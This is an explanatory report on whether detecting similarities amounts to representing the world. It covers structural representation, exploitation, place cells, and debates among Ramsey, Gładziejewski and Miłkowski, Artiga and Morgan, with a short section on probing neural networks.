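# Analogy, similarity detection and representation in minds and machines

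## What it means to detect a similarity, to represent and to model

Doctors faced with an odd rash, or judges with a new kind of contract, often cope by noticing that the case resembles an earlier one. On one influential view, much of human thought works this way. Critics of neural networks, the trained programs behind today's language models and image classifiers, often say that such programs only match new inputs to old ones. How much that matters depends on whether a system that detects resemblances thereby represents the world, as a map represents a city, or only reacts to it, as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke.

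To explain how a person, an animal or a machine manages a task, cognitive scientists usually suppose that something inside it represents something outside it. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes these internal representations as central to the field's explanations, though some researchers dispute the need for them. If detecting a similarity is enough to manage the task, and is only a way of reacting, the explanation may not need representations.

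### Three devices

An optical smoke alarm shines a light across a small chamber and sounds when particles scatter the light onto a sensor. Because it responds to particles, steam from a shower can set it off as well as smoke. The sensor responds to the scattered light in the same way in both cases, so calling the response to steam an error requires a standard from outside the mechanism, such as the job for which the manufacturer built the alarm. Nobody can use the alarm to reason about absent smoke, for example to work out where smoke would go if the kitchen caught fire.

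A program that stores ten thousand labelled photos as lists of numbers can label a new photo by measuring the distance from its list to every stored list and returning the label of the nearest. It responds to closeness between lists, so it can make mistakes. A husky photographed on snow may lie nearest to a wolf photographed on snow, and the program then prints "wolf". The stored photos outlast the animals in them, which looks like an advance on the alarm, but the program uses them only when someone supplies a new one. It also cannot draw any conclusion about wolves crossing rivers from a picture of a wolf and a picture of a river.

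A street map does not respond to anything, so it stays the same when the council closes a bridge. It can still be wrong, for example by showing a bridge where there is none, and it is useful when the city is far away. Before a trip, a traveller who has heard about the closure can use the map to find another route from her hotel to the station, one she has never walked.

Detecting a similarity is different from having one. The photo program detects a similarity between two photos, while the map is similar to the city but detects nothing. Much of the dispute is about whether a system that keeps comparing cases with one another can, by doing so, come to resemble the world in the way a map does.

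### Detectors and representations

A **detector** is an internal state whose function is to respond selectively to some condition. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, adds that it typically causes one particular effect further along, as the bending metal strip in a thermostat switches the furnace. Other authors use the terms "indicator" or "receptor". Some detectors have only two states, like the infrared sensor on a garage door, and others are graded, like a thermometer (both examples are from Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*). A detector can help its owner find something without responding to that thing directly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, describe bacteria that carry magnetic particles and follow them towards magnetic north, where the oxygen-free water they need reliably lies. On their account, a detector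 only needs to be causally selective in a useful way.

A **representation** is an internal state that stands for something (its content), can misrepresent it, and is used by the system because it stands for it. The last condition is close to one that Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, draws from the philosopher William Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, which requires the content to be relevant to what the state does. For example, whether someone says hello to a stranger depends on whether they represent the stranger as a friend or an enemy. With a paper map, a human reader connects the content to the map's use. There is no such reader inside a head or a machine, and positing one would leave unexplained how that reader represents anything. A theory therefore has to show how a mechanism alone can make content relevant to what the state does.

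**Misrepresentation** occurs when a state represents things as being a way they are not. Many simple theories of representation fail because they cannot account for it. Martínez gives the example of a toy theory, held by nobody, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall causes a certain state in an observer, and so does a white wall under a hidden red lamp. On the toy theory, the state means "red wall, or white wall under a red lamp", so it is never mistaken. By the same reasoning, a smoke alarm set off by steam makes no error, because it represents "smoke or steam". The most popular solution appeals to function. On this view, a state represents what evolution, learning or design selected it to track, and it is in error when it occurs without that thing. A theory must also allow for representations of things that do not exist, since people have beliefs about tree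 spirits.

Many scientists use "represent" far more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of usage. At the lowest, which is fairly common in machine learning, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. At the next, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a form that the system could use. At the highest, the system actually uses it. The lowest level cannot account for misrepresentation. In the paper's example, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, so information alone gives no reason to say that they now misrepresent it. The strict definition above belongs to the highest level; for the lowest, "carries information about" is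 a better phrase.

### Structural similarity and modelling

A map works because its parts are related as the parts of the city are. To state this exactly, take a set of internal items and a set of things in the world, and a function *f* that assigns each item to a thing and leaves no thing out. Let *R* be a relation among the items and *S* a relation among the things. The two sets are **structurally similar** under *f* when, for every pair of items *x* and *y*:

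*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

Artiga gives the same definition with different letters. We can easily check it on a map with three dots, *a*, *b* and *c*, which *f* assigns to the stations Harbour, Market and Castle. Let *R* be "an inked line joins them" and *S* be "a single stretch of track joins them". Both relations are symmetric, and no dot or station is joined to itself, so only three pairs need checking.

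| Pair of dots | Inked line? | Stations | Track? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | yes | Harbour, Market | yes |
| *b*, *c* | yes | Market, Castle | yes |
| *a*, *c* | no | Harbour, Castle | no |

The columns agree, so the map passes. If the printer had drawn the second line from *a* to *c* instead of from *b* to *c*, the columns would disagree in two of the three rows, though each dot would still stand for its station.

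*R* and *S* need not be relations of the same sort. On a sea chart, as Facchin points out, darker blue corresponds to deeper water. A model need not look like its target either. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a favourite example of the psychologist Kenneth Craik, was made of pulleys and levers but worked as the tides do in the respects that mattered. When *f* pairs items and things one to one, mathematicians call it an isomorphism; a homomorphism can also assign two items to one thing. The match can be partial, too. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat it as a matter of degree and note that a closer match is not always better, since a map with every detail of the territory would be too cumbersome to use.

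A problem with this definition is that structural similarity is very easy to achieve. If we put three coffee cups on a table, assign them to the three stations, and let *R* hold only between the first and second cups and between the second and third, the cups satisfy the condition but represent nothing. Morgan's example is the New York subway map, which might happen to match the connections among some population of neurons in a reader's brain without being a map of them. So a **structural representation**, or internal model, needs more than the match. The usual additional requirement is exploitation, which means that the system's success must depend on the similarity.

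**Modelling** is using a structural representation to work out something not currently given. The three-dot map has no mark for the journey from Harbour to Castle, but a traveller can work it out by combining two lines, which also shows her that she must go through Market. Artiga's own example is a map of Europe. Someone going from Paris to Berlin needs the dots to correspond to cities, but she also needs the connections and distances between the dots. Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out several actions in the model before risking one. The photo program stores and compares many items, but it does not model, because it never combines two of them to work out a third.

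### Surface likeness, relational likeness and analogy

The photo program matches on **surface similarity**, which is likeness in the features of the items themselves, such as colour, shape or wording. **Relational similarity** is likeness in how items are related. A bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although a bird looks nothing like a dog and a nest looks nothing like a kennel. The relation can be as simple as sameness. Two circles are like two squares in that the shapes in each pair match, and detecting this requires looking at both shapes in a pair.

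"Analogy" has a narrow and a broad sense, and authors switch between them. In the narrow sense, an **analogy** is a mapping between two situations that pairs items by their roles, such as bird with dog and nest with kennel. In the broad sense, it is any inexact match of something new to something old. The program that labeled a husky a wolf made an analogy only in the broad sense.

### Reading and changing the inside of a network

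A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up numbers from the previous layer, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. Training adjusts these weights to improve the network's outputs. A layer's **activation vector** is the list of its units' results at one moment. A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to identify a chosen fact from these vectors, such as whether a sentence is long or short. An **intervention** is a deliberate change to the network's internal state to test what that state causes.

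Probing became popular first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in activations, and adds that drawing conclusions from its presence still needs care. A probe may simply memorise which words go with which label instead of reading information from the network, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and see how well it does. A deeper worry is that a network may contain information it never uses. To test this, researchers can delete the direction that the probe reads and measure how far the network's performance drops, a method that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces to Elazar and colleagues.

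Being able to read a fact from a network's activations with a probe is not enough to show that the network uses that fact. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this in Pythia, a family of fairly small open language models. Xun trained probes of the form σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where *a* is the activation vector, *w* the learned weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts the result into a probability. Xun then pushed the activation vector along the probe's direction, replacing *a* with *a* + λ*ŵ*, where *ŵ* is *w* scaled to length one and λ sets the strength of the push. The probes read the target fact almost perfectly from the earliest training stage tested, yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, the push moved the models' answers no more than random pushes of the same size did. Xun used only the simplest possible push, at a single site, so the result does not prove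 that the models ignored the fact.

An intervention that succeeds is more informative. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works through a task in which the solver must judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, then compare the two judgments. Suppose one internal variable holds the judgment about the faces. Both faces are smiling, but a researcher sets the variable to "different". If the system then gives the wrong final answer, the one that would be right if the faces did differ, it was using the variable, and the researcher has deliberately caused it to misrepresent the faces.

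Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if researchers may use any translation between network and algorithm, however complicated, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Evidence from interventions therefore counts for more when the translation is simple, and when it also predicts what the network does with inputs that weren't used to find it.

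### Four claims that cannot all be true

With these terms in hand, the problem can take the form of four claims, each of which has something going for it:

1. Most cognition is analogical.
2. Drawing an analogy is detecting a similarity, and nothing more.
3. Detecting a similarity is not representing.
4. Most cognition represents the world.

If most cognition is analogy, analogy is only detection, and detection does not represent, then most cognition does not represent, which contradicts the last claim. This arrangement of the claims is this report's own way of laying out the dispute and does not come from any of the works discussed. "Analogy" must have the same sense throughout. The first two claims are most plausible in the broad sense, and both look doubtful in the narrow sense.

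Philosophers who hold that models represent and detectors do not cannot also accept that most cognition represents, that most cognition is analogical, and that analogy is mere detection. Ramsey thinks that network theories explain the mind largely in terms of receptors, and if those theories succeed, he is prepared to give up the claim that most cognition represents. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect models to explain a great deal of human thought. To keep the claim that most cognition represents, they would have to deny either that most cognition is analogical or that analogy is mere detection.

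Morgan argues that detectors and models do not differ in kind, which removes the usual reason for saying that detection falls short of representation. Others deny outright that it falls short. They hold that a whole system of similarities is itself a representation, because the similarities among its internal states can match the similarities among things, a match known as second-order isomorphism.

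The first claim is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's thesis that nearly all thinking is analogy. Anyone who accepts it and still thinks that thought is about the world must say either that analogy is more than detecting similarities or that detecting a similarity can represent something. Psychologists who hold that analogy requires represented relations choose the first option. They argue that to see that a kennel is to a dog as a nest is to a bird, a mind must represent the relation of living in something, and that sensitivity to likeness, however great, is not enough.

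## The view that models represent and detectors do not

Neuroscientists routinely call detectors representations. When a cell in the visual cortex fires at edges, for example, they say it represents an edge. Philosophers who think detecting something is not enough to represent it have to explain what a model has that such a cell lacks. William Ramsey argued in 2007 that such a cell has no role that depends on what it supposedly stands for. Writers from Kenneth Craik in 1943 to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski in 2017 have tried to show that a model does have such a role.

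### Ramsey's demand

A psychologist who wanted to explain some mental ability without representations would presumably describe internal states that switch on when particular inputs arrive and then cause particular outputs. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, points out that many researchers would count those states as representations of the inputs, which makes an account without representations almost impossible to imagine. He thinks something has gone wrong here, because it should be possible for the claim that minds work by representing to turn out false. He compares the situation to that of Copernicus, who kept the solid spheres of the older astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the spheres held the stars in formation as they circled the Earth, but they were no longer needed once the Earth turned and the stars could stand still.

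Ramsey therefore poses what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who claims that a mechanism contains a representation must say what the state does there that makes it a representation, and the answer must show that the state's content is relevant to its effects. He imagines a biologist who calls some structure in an organism a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. That structure is a sponge, however much it matters to the organism. Likewise, a supposed representation that only passes causal influence from one part of a system to another is a relay.

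Explaining how a state serves as a representation is different from explaining how it gets its content. The position of a compass needle depends on magnetic north, which may be why it indicates north rather than, say, the time. But someone who understood the magnetism and didn't know that walkers steer by compasses would not know how the needle serves as a representation. Recent work, such as Ward (2026), still starts from Ramsey's separation of the two problems.

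Ramsey's main opponent on detectors is the philosopher Fred Dretske. According to Sprevak's *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (2011), Dretske holds that a state represents a condition if it depends lawfully on that condition and became part of the system because of that dependence. Ramsey replies that the firing pin of a gun satisfies this account. The pin's movement depends reliably on the trigger, and gunsmiths put it there for that reason, yet nobody supposes that the pin represents the trigger. Likewise, saying that the state of a smoke alarm's sensor has the content "smoke" explains nothing further about why the siren sounds. Another chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, *The receptor notion and its problems* (Ramsey, 2007), extends this verdict to the detectors that neuroscientists, network modellers and students of animal behaviour describe.

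One way to defend the claim that detectors represent is to limit it to certain kinds of system. *Representation Re-construed* adds the background condition that people ascribe natural representations only to systems they regard as organisms. This excludes guns and fits the way scientists talk. But an edge detector might still play the same role as a gun's firing pin and differ only in its surroundings.

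Sprevak has a better reply. A face detector rarely works alone, and neuroscientists treat it as part of a wider model of the surroundings, in which its activity can stand in for a face when the brain draws inferences. It may therefore count as a representation because it belongs to a model. This limits how much of neuroscience Ramsey can dismiss, but it does not refute his main claim, since a detector by itself would still be a relay. The reply also depends on whether models can meet the demand.

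### From small-scale models to structural resemblance

Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". He used "relation-structure" to mean a fact about how a physical device works. Kelvin's tide predictor combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows the rise and fall of the water, according to a passage from Craik's book reprinted on the website Farnam Street. The user translates facts about the sea into gear positions, the gears move mechanically to new positions, and the user translates these back into a height of water. Craik thought that reasoning has the same three stages. The sea plays no part in the middle stage, whereas a smoke alarm does nothing useful unless there is something in the air to detect.

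Later authors kept different parts of this idea. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a Cambridge thesis, takes from Craik the ideas that the brain uses simplified models that resemble their targets in structure, that the main function of these models is prediction, and that the brain is a regulator. The philosopher Robert Cummins was more concerned with explanation. In 1989 he advised philosophers to ask what role mental representation plays in a particular scientific theory instead of what it is in general, and Ramsey largely follows this advice. In a 1996 book, Cummins identified representing a thing with sharing its structure.

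*The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) quotes a more cautious definition, which Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie gave in 2004. One system structurally resembles another when the physical relations among its objects preserve some aspects of how the other system's objects are organised. Simpler theories of resemblance have trouble with the fact that nothing in a person's brain turns red and square when she looks at a red square, and this definition avoids that problem.

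Ramsey thinks internal models meet his demand. If a system reaches true conclusions about a city by working through the parts of an internal map, we can understand why the conclusions are true only if we take those parts to stand for parts of the city. He borrows the terms "icon" and "index" from the philosopher Charles Peirce. An icon is a sign connected to its object by similar structure, as a map is to a city, and an index is a sign connected to its object by a cause, as tree rings are to the age of the tree. According to Ramsey, a mechanism with no mind inside it can use something as an icon but not as an index.

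### Why similarity alone is too cheap

Any theory that rests on structural similarity faces a difficulty that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Russell had held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman answered that such knowledge would amount to little more than knowing how many things there are, because any collection with enough members can be given any structure.

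The three coffee cups that matched the three stations are an example of this. Only the number of cups mattered, and the same method works in general. For any one-to-one assignment *f* and any relation *S* among the things, we can define *R*(*x*, *y*) to mean *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)), which automatically satisfies the condition for structural similarity.

Structural matches are easy to find even among relations that exist whether or not anyone has made an assignment, such as the physical relations O'Brien and Opie specify. Allowing only such relations would exclude the one among the cups, which is just a list of pairs that no measurement of the table would reveal. But Sprevak notes that the letters on his car's registration plate are isomorphic to the letters of his dog's name. If each has three letters, for instance, the relation of coming earlier in the row matches perfectly, yet the plate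 does not represent the name. He adds that structural similarity is symmetric, unlike representation, since a city is not a map of its map.

Even the structure of a real map does not fully determine what its parts stand for. The three dots stand for Harbour, Market and Castle, with lines from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Every line would still match a stretch of track if the first dot stood for Castle and the third for Harbour, so the lines alone do not determine which end is the harbour.

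An example of Ramsey's suggests that the missing element is use. Driftwood on an uninhabited beach might happen to lie in a pattern that matches the route to a nearby lake. Ramsey thinks the driftwood represents nothing, but that it would if someone came along and used it as a map, even though neither the wood nor the lake would have changed.

### Exploitation as a causal claim

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea turned this thought into a condition on theories of the mind. They require a correspondence to be "fuel for success", a phrase that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski adopt. The cups, the number plate and the unused driftwood all fail this condition, because nobody's success depends on the match. Artiga reports that Shea also requires relations among the internal items to affect later processing or behaviour.

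This requirement is harder to satisfy than it may appear. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, so the tissue looks like a map. According to one hypothesis that Artiga discusses, the layout exists only to save energy, because strongly connected cells use less of it when they lie close together. If so, moving the cells around while keeping each one's inputs and outputs would leave vision as good as before, and the brain would not be exploiting the match between the layout and the field of view.

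Gładziejewski and Miłkowski thought that earlier authors had left exploitation vague, and they proposed to understand it as a kind of causation. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which *X* causes *Y* if there are circumstances where an intervention that changed *X*, and no other variable, would change *Y*. The intervention must not affect *Y* except through *X*. Pushing up the needle of a barometer does not improve the weather, so the needle's position does not cause the weather, however closely the two are correlated.

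In their test, *X* is the degree of structural similarity between an internal structure and its target, from no match to a complete one. *Y* is how well the mechanism performs its function, such as how often a rat finds the food in a maze. The system exploits the similarity if interventions that raise *X* also raise *Y*, and interventions that lower *X* also lower *Y*. They expect this to hold over only part of the range of *X*. A model that copies every accident of past experience will predict new cases badly, for the same reason that a curve fitted through every data point does.

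Artiga applies a version of the test to a cricket. Some nocturnal crickets flee when they hear the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose a cell in the cricket's ear fires fifty times faster when ultrasound is present. Artiga imagines injecting a substance that changes the ratio from fifty to a hundred but leaves the cell switching between its two states at the right moments. The relation between the states has changed, but the cricket escapes just as often. So the cricket exploits the match between each state and the presence or absence of ultrasound, but not any match between relations. A traveller would get lost if we made a comparable change to her map by moving the dots around while leaving each with its correct name.

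### Whether the structure does all the causing

Changing a similarity requires changing one of the things that are similar. An experimenter can distort a rat's internal map only by changing the rat's brain. The new state of the brain seems enough to explain whatever the rat then does, so the similarity appears to add nothing to the explanation.

In reply, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski distinguish what an animal does from whether it succeeds. In a simple case, two passages lead to the food in a maze, a rat takes whichever passage its map shows as shorter, and an experimenter can alter both the map and the maze.

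| Shorter passage on the map | Shorter passage in the maze | The rat goes | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | short |
| right | left | right | long |
| left | right | left | long |
| right | right | right | short |

The map alone determines where the rat goes, but not whether it takes the short route. Changing the map from "left" to "right" makes the rat's choice wrong in one maze and correct in the other. Woodward requires a causal relation to be systematic, so that each value of the cause goes with a particular value of the effect, and to remain stable when the background changes. The relation between the map's structure and success meets neither requirement, while the relation between similarity and success meets both.

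In 2023 the philosopher Matej Kohár gave the objection a newer form. He argued that an internal structure's similarity to its target depends on the structure itself, so the structure can explain success on its own. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, answer that a relation between two things cannot depend on only one of them. They are right, but a critic can still hold that the brain and the maze jointly cause success, and that "similarity" is merely a name for some of their combinations. This is hard to refute for the maze with two passages, because the table lists every combination. It is less attractive for a maze with fifty junctions, where the list would be enormous but the rule that closer matches bring better navigation would still cover it.

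Passing the causal test is not enough to make something a representation, because a door key passes it. The deeper cuts in the key sit under the longer pins in the lock. If we file the key down, it stops working until a locksmith refits the lock to it. The key's success depends on its match with the lock, but nobody thinks that a key represents its lock. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add a requirement that the key does not meet.

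### The two navigators

They describe two people who cross a city by the same route, and whom an observer could not tell apart by their movements alone. Person A has made the journey many times. She turns left when she sees the church and right at the second crossing, and has no need to plan. Person B has never been to the city and follows satellite navigation.

Landmarks in the city control A's turns, each setting off the right response when she reaches it. B's turns depend on calculations inside the navigation system, which uses its stored map to work out the next instruction. If the church were demolished, A would be stranded at her first turn, while B would walk past the rubble and turn left as usual. If the stored map were out of date, B would try to enter a street that no longer exists, a mistake A would not make.

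On this view, detectors work as A does. They respond selectively to conditions, and those conditions control the response. A model has an internal source of control, so its changes depend at least partly on its own organisation. This is why a system can use a model when the target is absent. Someone can trace a route on a digital map for a journey she will make next year, or one she will never make. A journey that does not exist cannot cause anything, so her use of the map cannot be a reaction to it.

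Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that using a model in the absence of its target involves three things. An internal process changes the model over time. Another part of the system uses the outcome, for instance to choose between actions. The choice turns out well to the extent that the internal changes resemble what would happen in the world. A door key does not meet the first condition, because nothing happens inside it.

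They think a system can also represent a target that is present. They imagine a system with no senses whose internal states change in step with its surroundings. From outside it might look like an elaborate thermostat, but its surroundings do not drive its states, so only the resemblance between the internal and external processes could explain why it copes. Such a system would be fragile, since small errors would build up with nothing to correct them. They expect real animals to combine models with detectors. Theories of predictive processing describe one such combination, in which an internal model predicts sensory signals and the mismatch between prediction and signal corrects the model. Even B's navigation system needs satellite signals to establish where she is.

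### Place cells in the hippocampus

Defenders of this view most often cite the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, as a biological example. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, that fire mainly when the animal is in one particular area. A single place cell looks like a detector of the rat's position, but the argument that the rat has an internal map depends on the relations among many place cells.

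Artiga notes that two neighbouring place cells are hardly more likely to stand for neighbouring places than two cells chosen at random, so the map is not laid out in the tissue. Instead, the cells' pattern of activity matches the layout of the environment. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, so the tendency of cells to fire together corresponds to the closeness of places. This also supports Sprevak's point about face detectors, since the parts of the map are themselves detectors, and they form a map, if they do, because of how they are connected and used.

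Researchers have also recorded these cells firing in sequence when the rat is not moving through the corresponding places. Before a run along a track, while the rat is still at the start, the cells sometimes fire in the same order as they will during the run. Sequences also occur during sleep. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster described sequences that depict future paths to a remembered goal. These findings do not establish that the rat tries out several routes internally and picks the shortest. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say only that the sequences presumably serve planning, and Artiga explicitly adopts the idea as a supposition.

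The recordings are evidence of a structural similarity and of activity that precedes the rat's movements. They do not show that the rat exploits the similarity, because that is a claim about what would happen if the similarity were worse. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore propose putting a rat in a maze it has already learned, distorting by a measured amount the pattern in which its place cells activate one another, and counting how often it finds the food. If the rat exploits the similarity, its performance should fall in proportion to the distortion.

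A fall in performance would not be conclusive, because interfering with thousands of cells might just confuse the rat. Their distinction between action and success suggests a control, which is to rebuild the maze to fit the distorted map. If the rat's success depends on the match between map and maze, its performance should recover, but if it was merely confused, it would do no better in the new maze.

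Some experiments have partly tested this. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which such sequences often occur, while rats were learning to alternate between the arms of a track. The rats learned and performed worse, although their place cells still responded normally to location. This is evidence that the bursts are useful, but the experiment removed them rather than distorting what they depicted. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate small groups of place cells in mice performing a memory task in virtual reality. Activating cells for places that mattered in the task was enough to bias the animals' behaviour. The proposed experiment would go further by varying the degree of match and measuring success.

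### Current versions of the theory

Lee and Calder list four conditions for representation that recent authors generally accept: an internal structure corresponds to the target; this correspondence guides the system's action; the system can use the structure when disconnected from the target; and the system can detect errors in the structure. They regard these conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

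Mamak and Miłkowski accept all of these conditions except the strong form of disconnection. They think a perceptual state can represent its object while still linked to it through the senses. Ward applies disconnection to a different kind of state, the kind that directs what a system does. Ward requires such states to be separable from particular behaviours, so a state tied to one fixed response would not count as a representation.

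Mamak and Miłkowski's argument relies heavily on error detection. Philosophers have long debated whether the frog's bug detector, a standard example in this literature, represents flies, food or small dark moving things. Frogs, however, do not seem to register any conflict when they swallow a dummy instead of an insect. Mamak and Miłkowski conclude that the detector may not represent anything, because a difference between two proposed contents does not matter to the frog if no error of its own could reveal it. They explain error detection by the fact that one pattern of brain activity can correspond to several things at once, perhaps to an object's shape in one stream of processing and to its motion in another. A system that compares the streams can find that they disagree, and so can detect some of its own mistakes without any outside view of the world.

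Artiga is more doubtful. He argues that authors mean different things by "exploiting a structural similarity" and distinguishes five increasingly strict readings, of which the cricket's ear meets only the loosest.

| What the reading requires | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The match helps to explain why each state works | A cricket's cell for ultrasound |
| The system also uses the relations between states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
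| Some component responds to those relations | Cells that fire in time to mark two features as belonging to one object |
| The system performs several kinds of mathematical operation on the states | An insect that steers by comparing a stored view with the present one |
| The system can use the structure without current input | A rat's map of its surroundings |

On Artiga's fourth reading, comparing two cases can be part of a structural representation, provided that the amount of difference stands for something and the system uses it that way. The insect that steers by a stored view is an example. After finding food near a landmark, it keeps a snapshot of the scene, and on later trips it moves so as to reduce the difference between the snapshot and what it sees. The size of the difference corresponds to the distance still to go, and if that correspondence failed, the insect would forage badly.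 A program that labels a photo by finding its nearest stored neighbour also computes differences, but it uses them only to choose a label.

Artiga suspects that the conditions added by the stricter readings, rather than the similarity, make the rat's map a convincing example of representation. On almost any theory, thinking about absent things is a mark of representation, so a rat that plans a route would be a convincing example whatever its map was like. Defenders can point out that the planning succeeds only if the map matches the maze. Artiga accepts that the match helps to explain the success, but he thinks the same is loosely true of simple detectors, so he doubts that the match explains why the map counts as a representation.

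He also doubts that the conditions belong together. An animal's daily clock can keep time for days without sunlight, so it works without current input, yet it may only be a detector of the hour. If the features said to distinguish models occur separately in nature, "structural representation" may refer to a collection of useful abilities rather than a single kind of thing. Morgan goes further and argues that even the metal strip in a thermostat exploits a structural similarity, which would mean that models and detectors do not differ in kind.

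## The view that detectors and models do not differ in kind

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals, one of which expands more than the other as it warms. The strip bends further as the room gets hotter, until it breaks an electrical contact and shuts off the furnace. Philosophers usually treat the strip as a plain detector, but Morgan argues that it does not differ in kind from a model, and then extends the argument to every detector.

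### The thermostat argument

The argument concerns the whole range of shapes the strip can take. Each shape corresponds to the temperature that produces it. Let *R* be "is more bent than" and *S* be "is hotter than". One shape is more bent than another exactly when a higher temperature produces it, so the shapes match the temperatures as the dots on a map match the stations.

Many detectors are graded like this, including cells in fruit flies whose activity rises with temperature. Others have only two states, but Morgan thinks they also match their targets, though more coarsely. The oil light on a dashboard distinguishes fewer conditions than the fuel gauge, but it is just as much a measuring instrument.

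Theorists agree that a match alone is not enough for representation, so Morgan also compares full theories of the two kinds of state. For structural representation he uses the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account, which has three conditions: the internal system matches the external one, causal links from the external system maintain the match, and the internal system guides behaviour towards the external one. For detectors he uses Dretske's account, which also requires that the state depend on its target and be used to guide behaviour. The only difference is that Gallistel requires a match, and any state that varies reliably with its target automatically has one. Gallistel and Dretske both count animals' daily clocks as representations. Neither account covers the 47-hour "clock" of a Somalian cavefish that has evolved in darkness for millions of years, because that clock responds to nothing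 outside the fish.

Morgan's claim that all models are detectors depends largely on Gallistel's causal condition. The condition requires every structural representation to respond to its target, which is most of what it takes to be a detector. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have no such condition, and they allow for a model in a system without senses. Anyone who sides with them can deny that all models are detectors, but still has to deal with the other half of Morgan's claim, that all detectors are models.

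### Scrambling the strip

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that a thermostat has a structural match but does not need it. They imagine altering the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. They say the thermostat would still work as long as each shape occurred at only one temperature and put the furnace into the right state. A map with its parts rearranged in this way would be useless.

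Whether they are right about the thermostat depends on how the furnace responds to the strip. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and the furnace runs whenever the strip's tip has moved less than 2.5 millimetres. The table compares a normal strip with one whose positions at 19 and 23 degrees are swapped.

| Temperature | Furnace should be | Normal tip position | Furnace is | Scrambled tip position | Furnace is |
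|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | on | 1 mm | on | 1 mm | on |
| 19° | on | 2 mm | on | 4 mm | off |
| 21° | off | 3 mm | off | 3 mm | off |
| 23° | off | 4 mm | off | 2 mm | on |

With its strip scrambled, the thermostat heats a room that is already too warm and lets a cool one get colder. An engineer could repair it by giving each position its own contact, wired to "on" or "off". The order of the positions would then no longer matter, so the repaired device would fit Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's description. But an ordinary thermostat has a single contact, and its rule depends on the order.

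The thermostat, however, depends on little of the order among its strip's positions. If the positions for 17 and 19 degrees were swapped, it would still work, because both lie on the same side of the contact. A heater that burns more fuel the further the room is below 20 degrees uses more of that order. If its output is *k*(20 − *T*), where *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature indicated by the strip's position, the same swap would make it burn too much fuel at 19 degrees and too little at 17. Anyone would call this heater a detector, and it uses relations among its states.

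The comparison with the map is also uneven, because it allows the thermostat's wiring to change to suit the scrambled strip but does not allow the map's reader to change. The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro make a similar point about a patch of brain cells whose active members form a square. The same cells could lie in a single row, or be scattered, and still represent a square if the processes that used them treated the right cells as neighbours. Scrambling harms both the ordinary thermostat and the map if the wiring and the reader stay fixed, but it need not harm either if they can change.

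So the reply shows only that some detectors do not use structure. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so someone could rank the calls to match. But as Nicholas Shea points out, the monkeys do not use any such ranking. Whether a particular detector exploits a structural match depends on its mechanism, not on whether we call it a detector.

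### Control from inside

The fuel-adjusting heater exploits structure, but the room controls what it does. It therefore fails Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's other condition, which is that a model must have an internal source of control that lets it run without its target.

Morgan had already considered a similar condition and offered plants as counterexamples. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and it can keep doing this for several days without sunlight. Even in the dark, *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, uses its clock to build up chemical defences before plant-eating insects become active. These plants' clocks match the cycle of day and night, guide what the plants do and run without current input, yet nobody supposes that the plants remember or imagine anything.

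Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can accept these cases. They say that their conditions are minimal and that structural representations form a continuum, from simple and ancient ones to those behind human reasoning and imagery. They can still distinguish detectors from models, but this distinction does not match the one between things without minds and things with them. Morgan thinks many writers go wrong here because they have in mind someone planning a holiday but offer a definition that a plant can satisfy.

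He adds that detectors, too, can be active without their usual stimuli. Cells early in the brain's visual pathway, where the classic edge detectors are, seem to become active when people imagine a scene. If so, the same cell can work as a detector at one moment and as part of a model at another.

### If detectors represent as well

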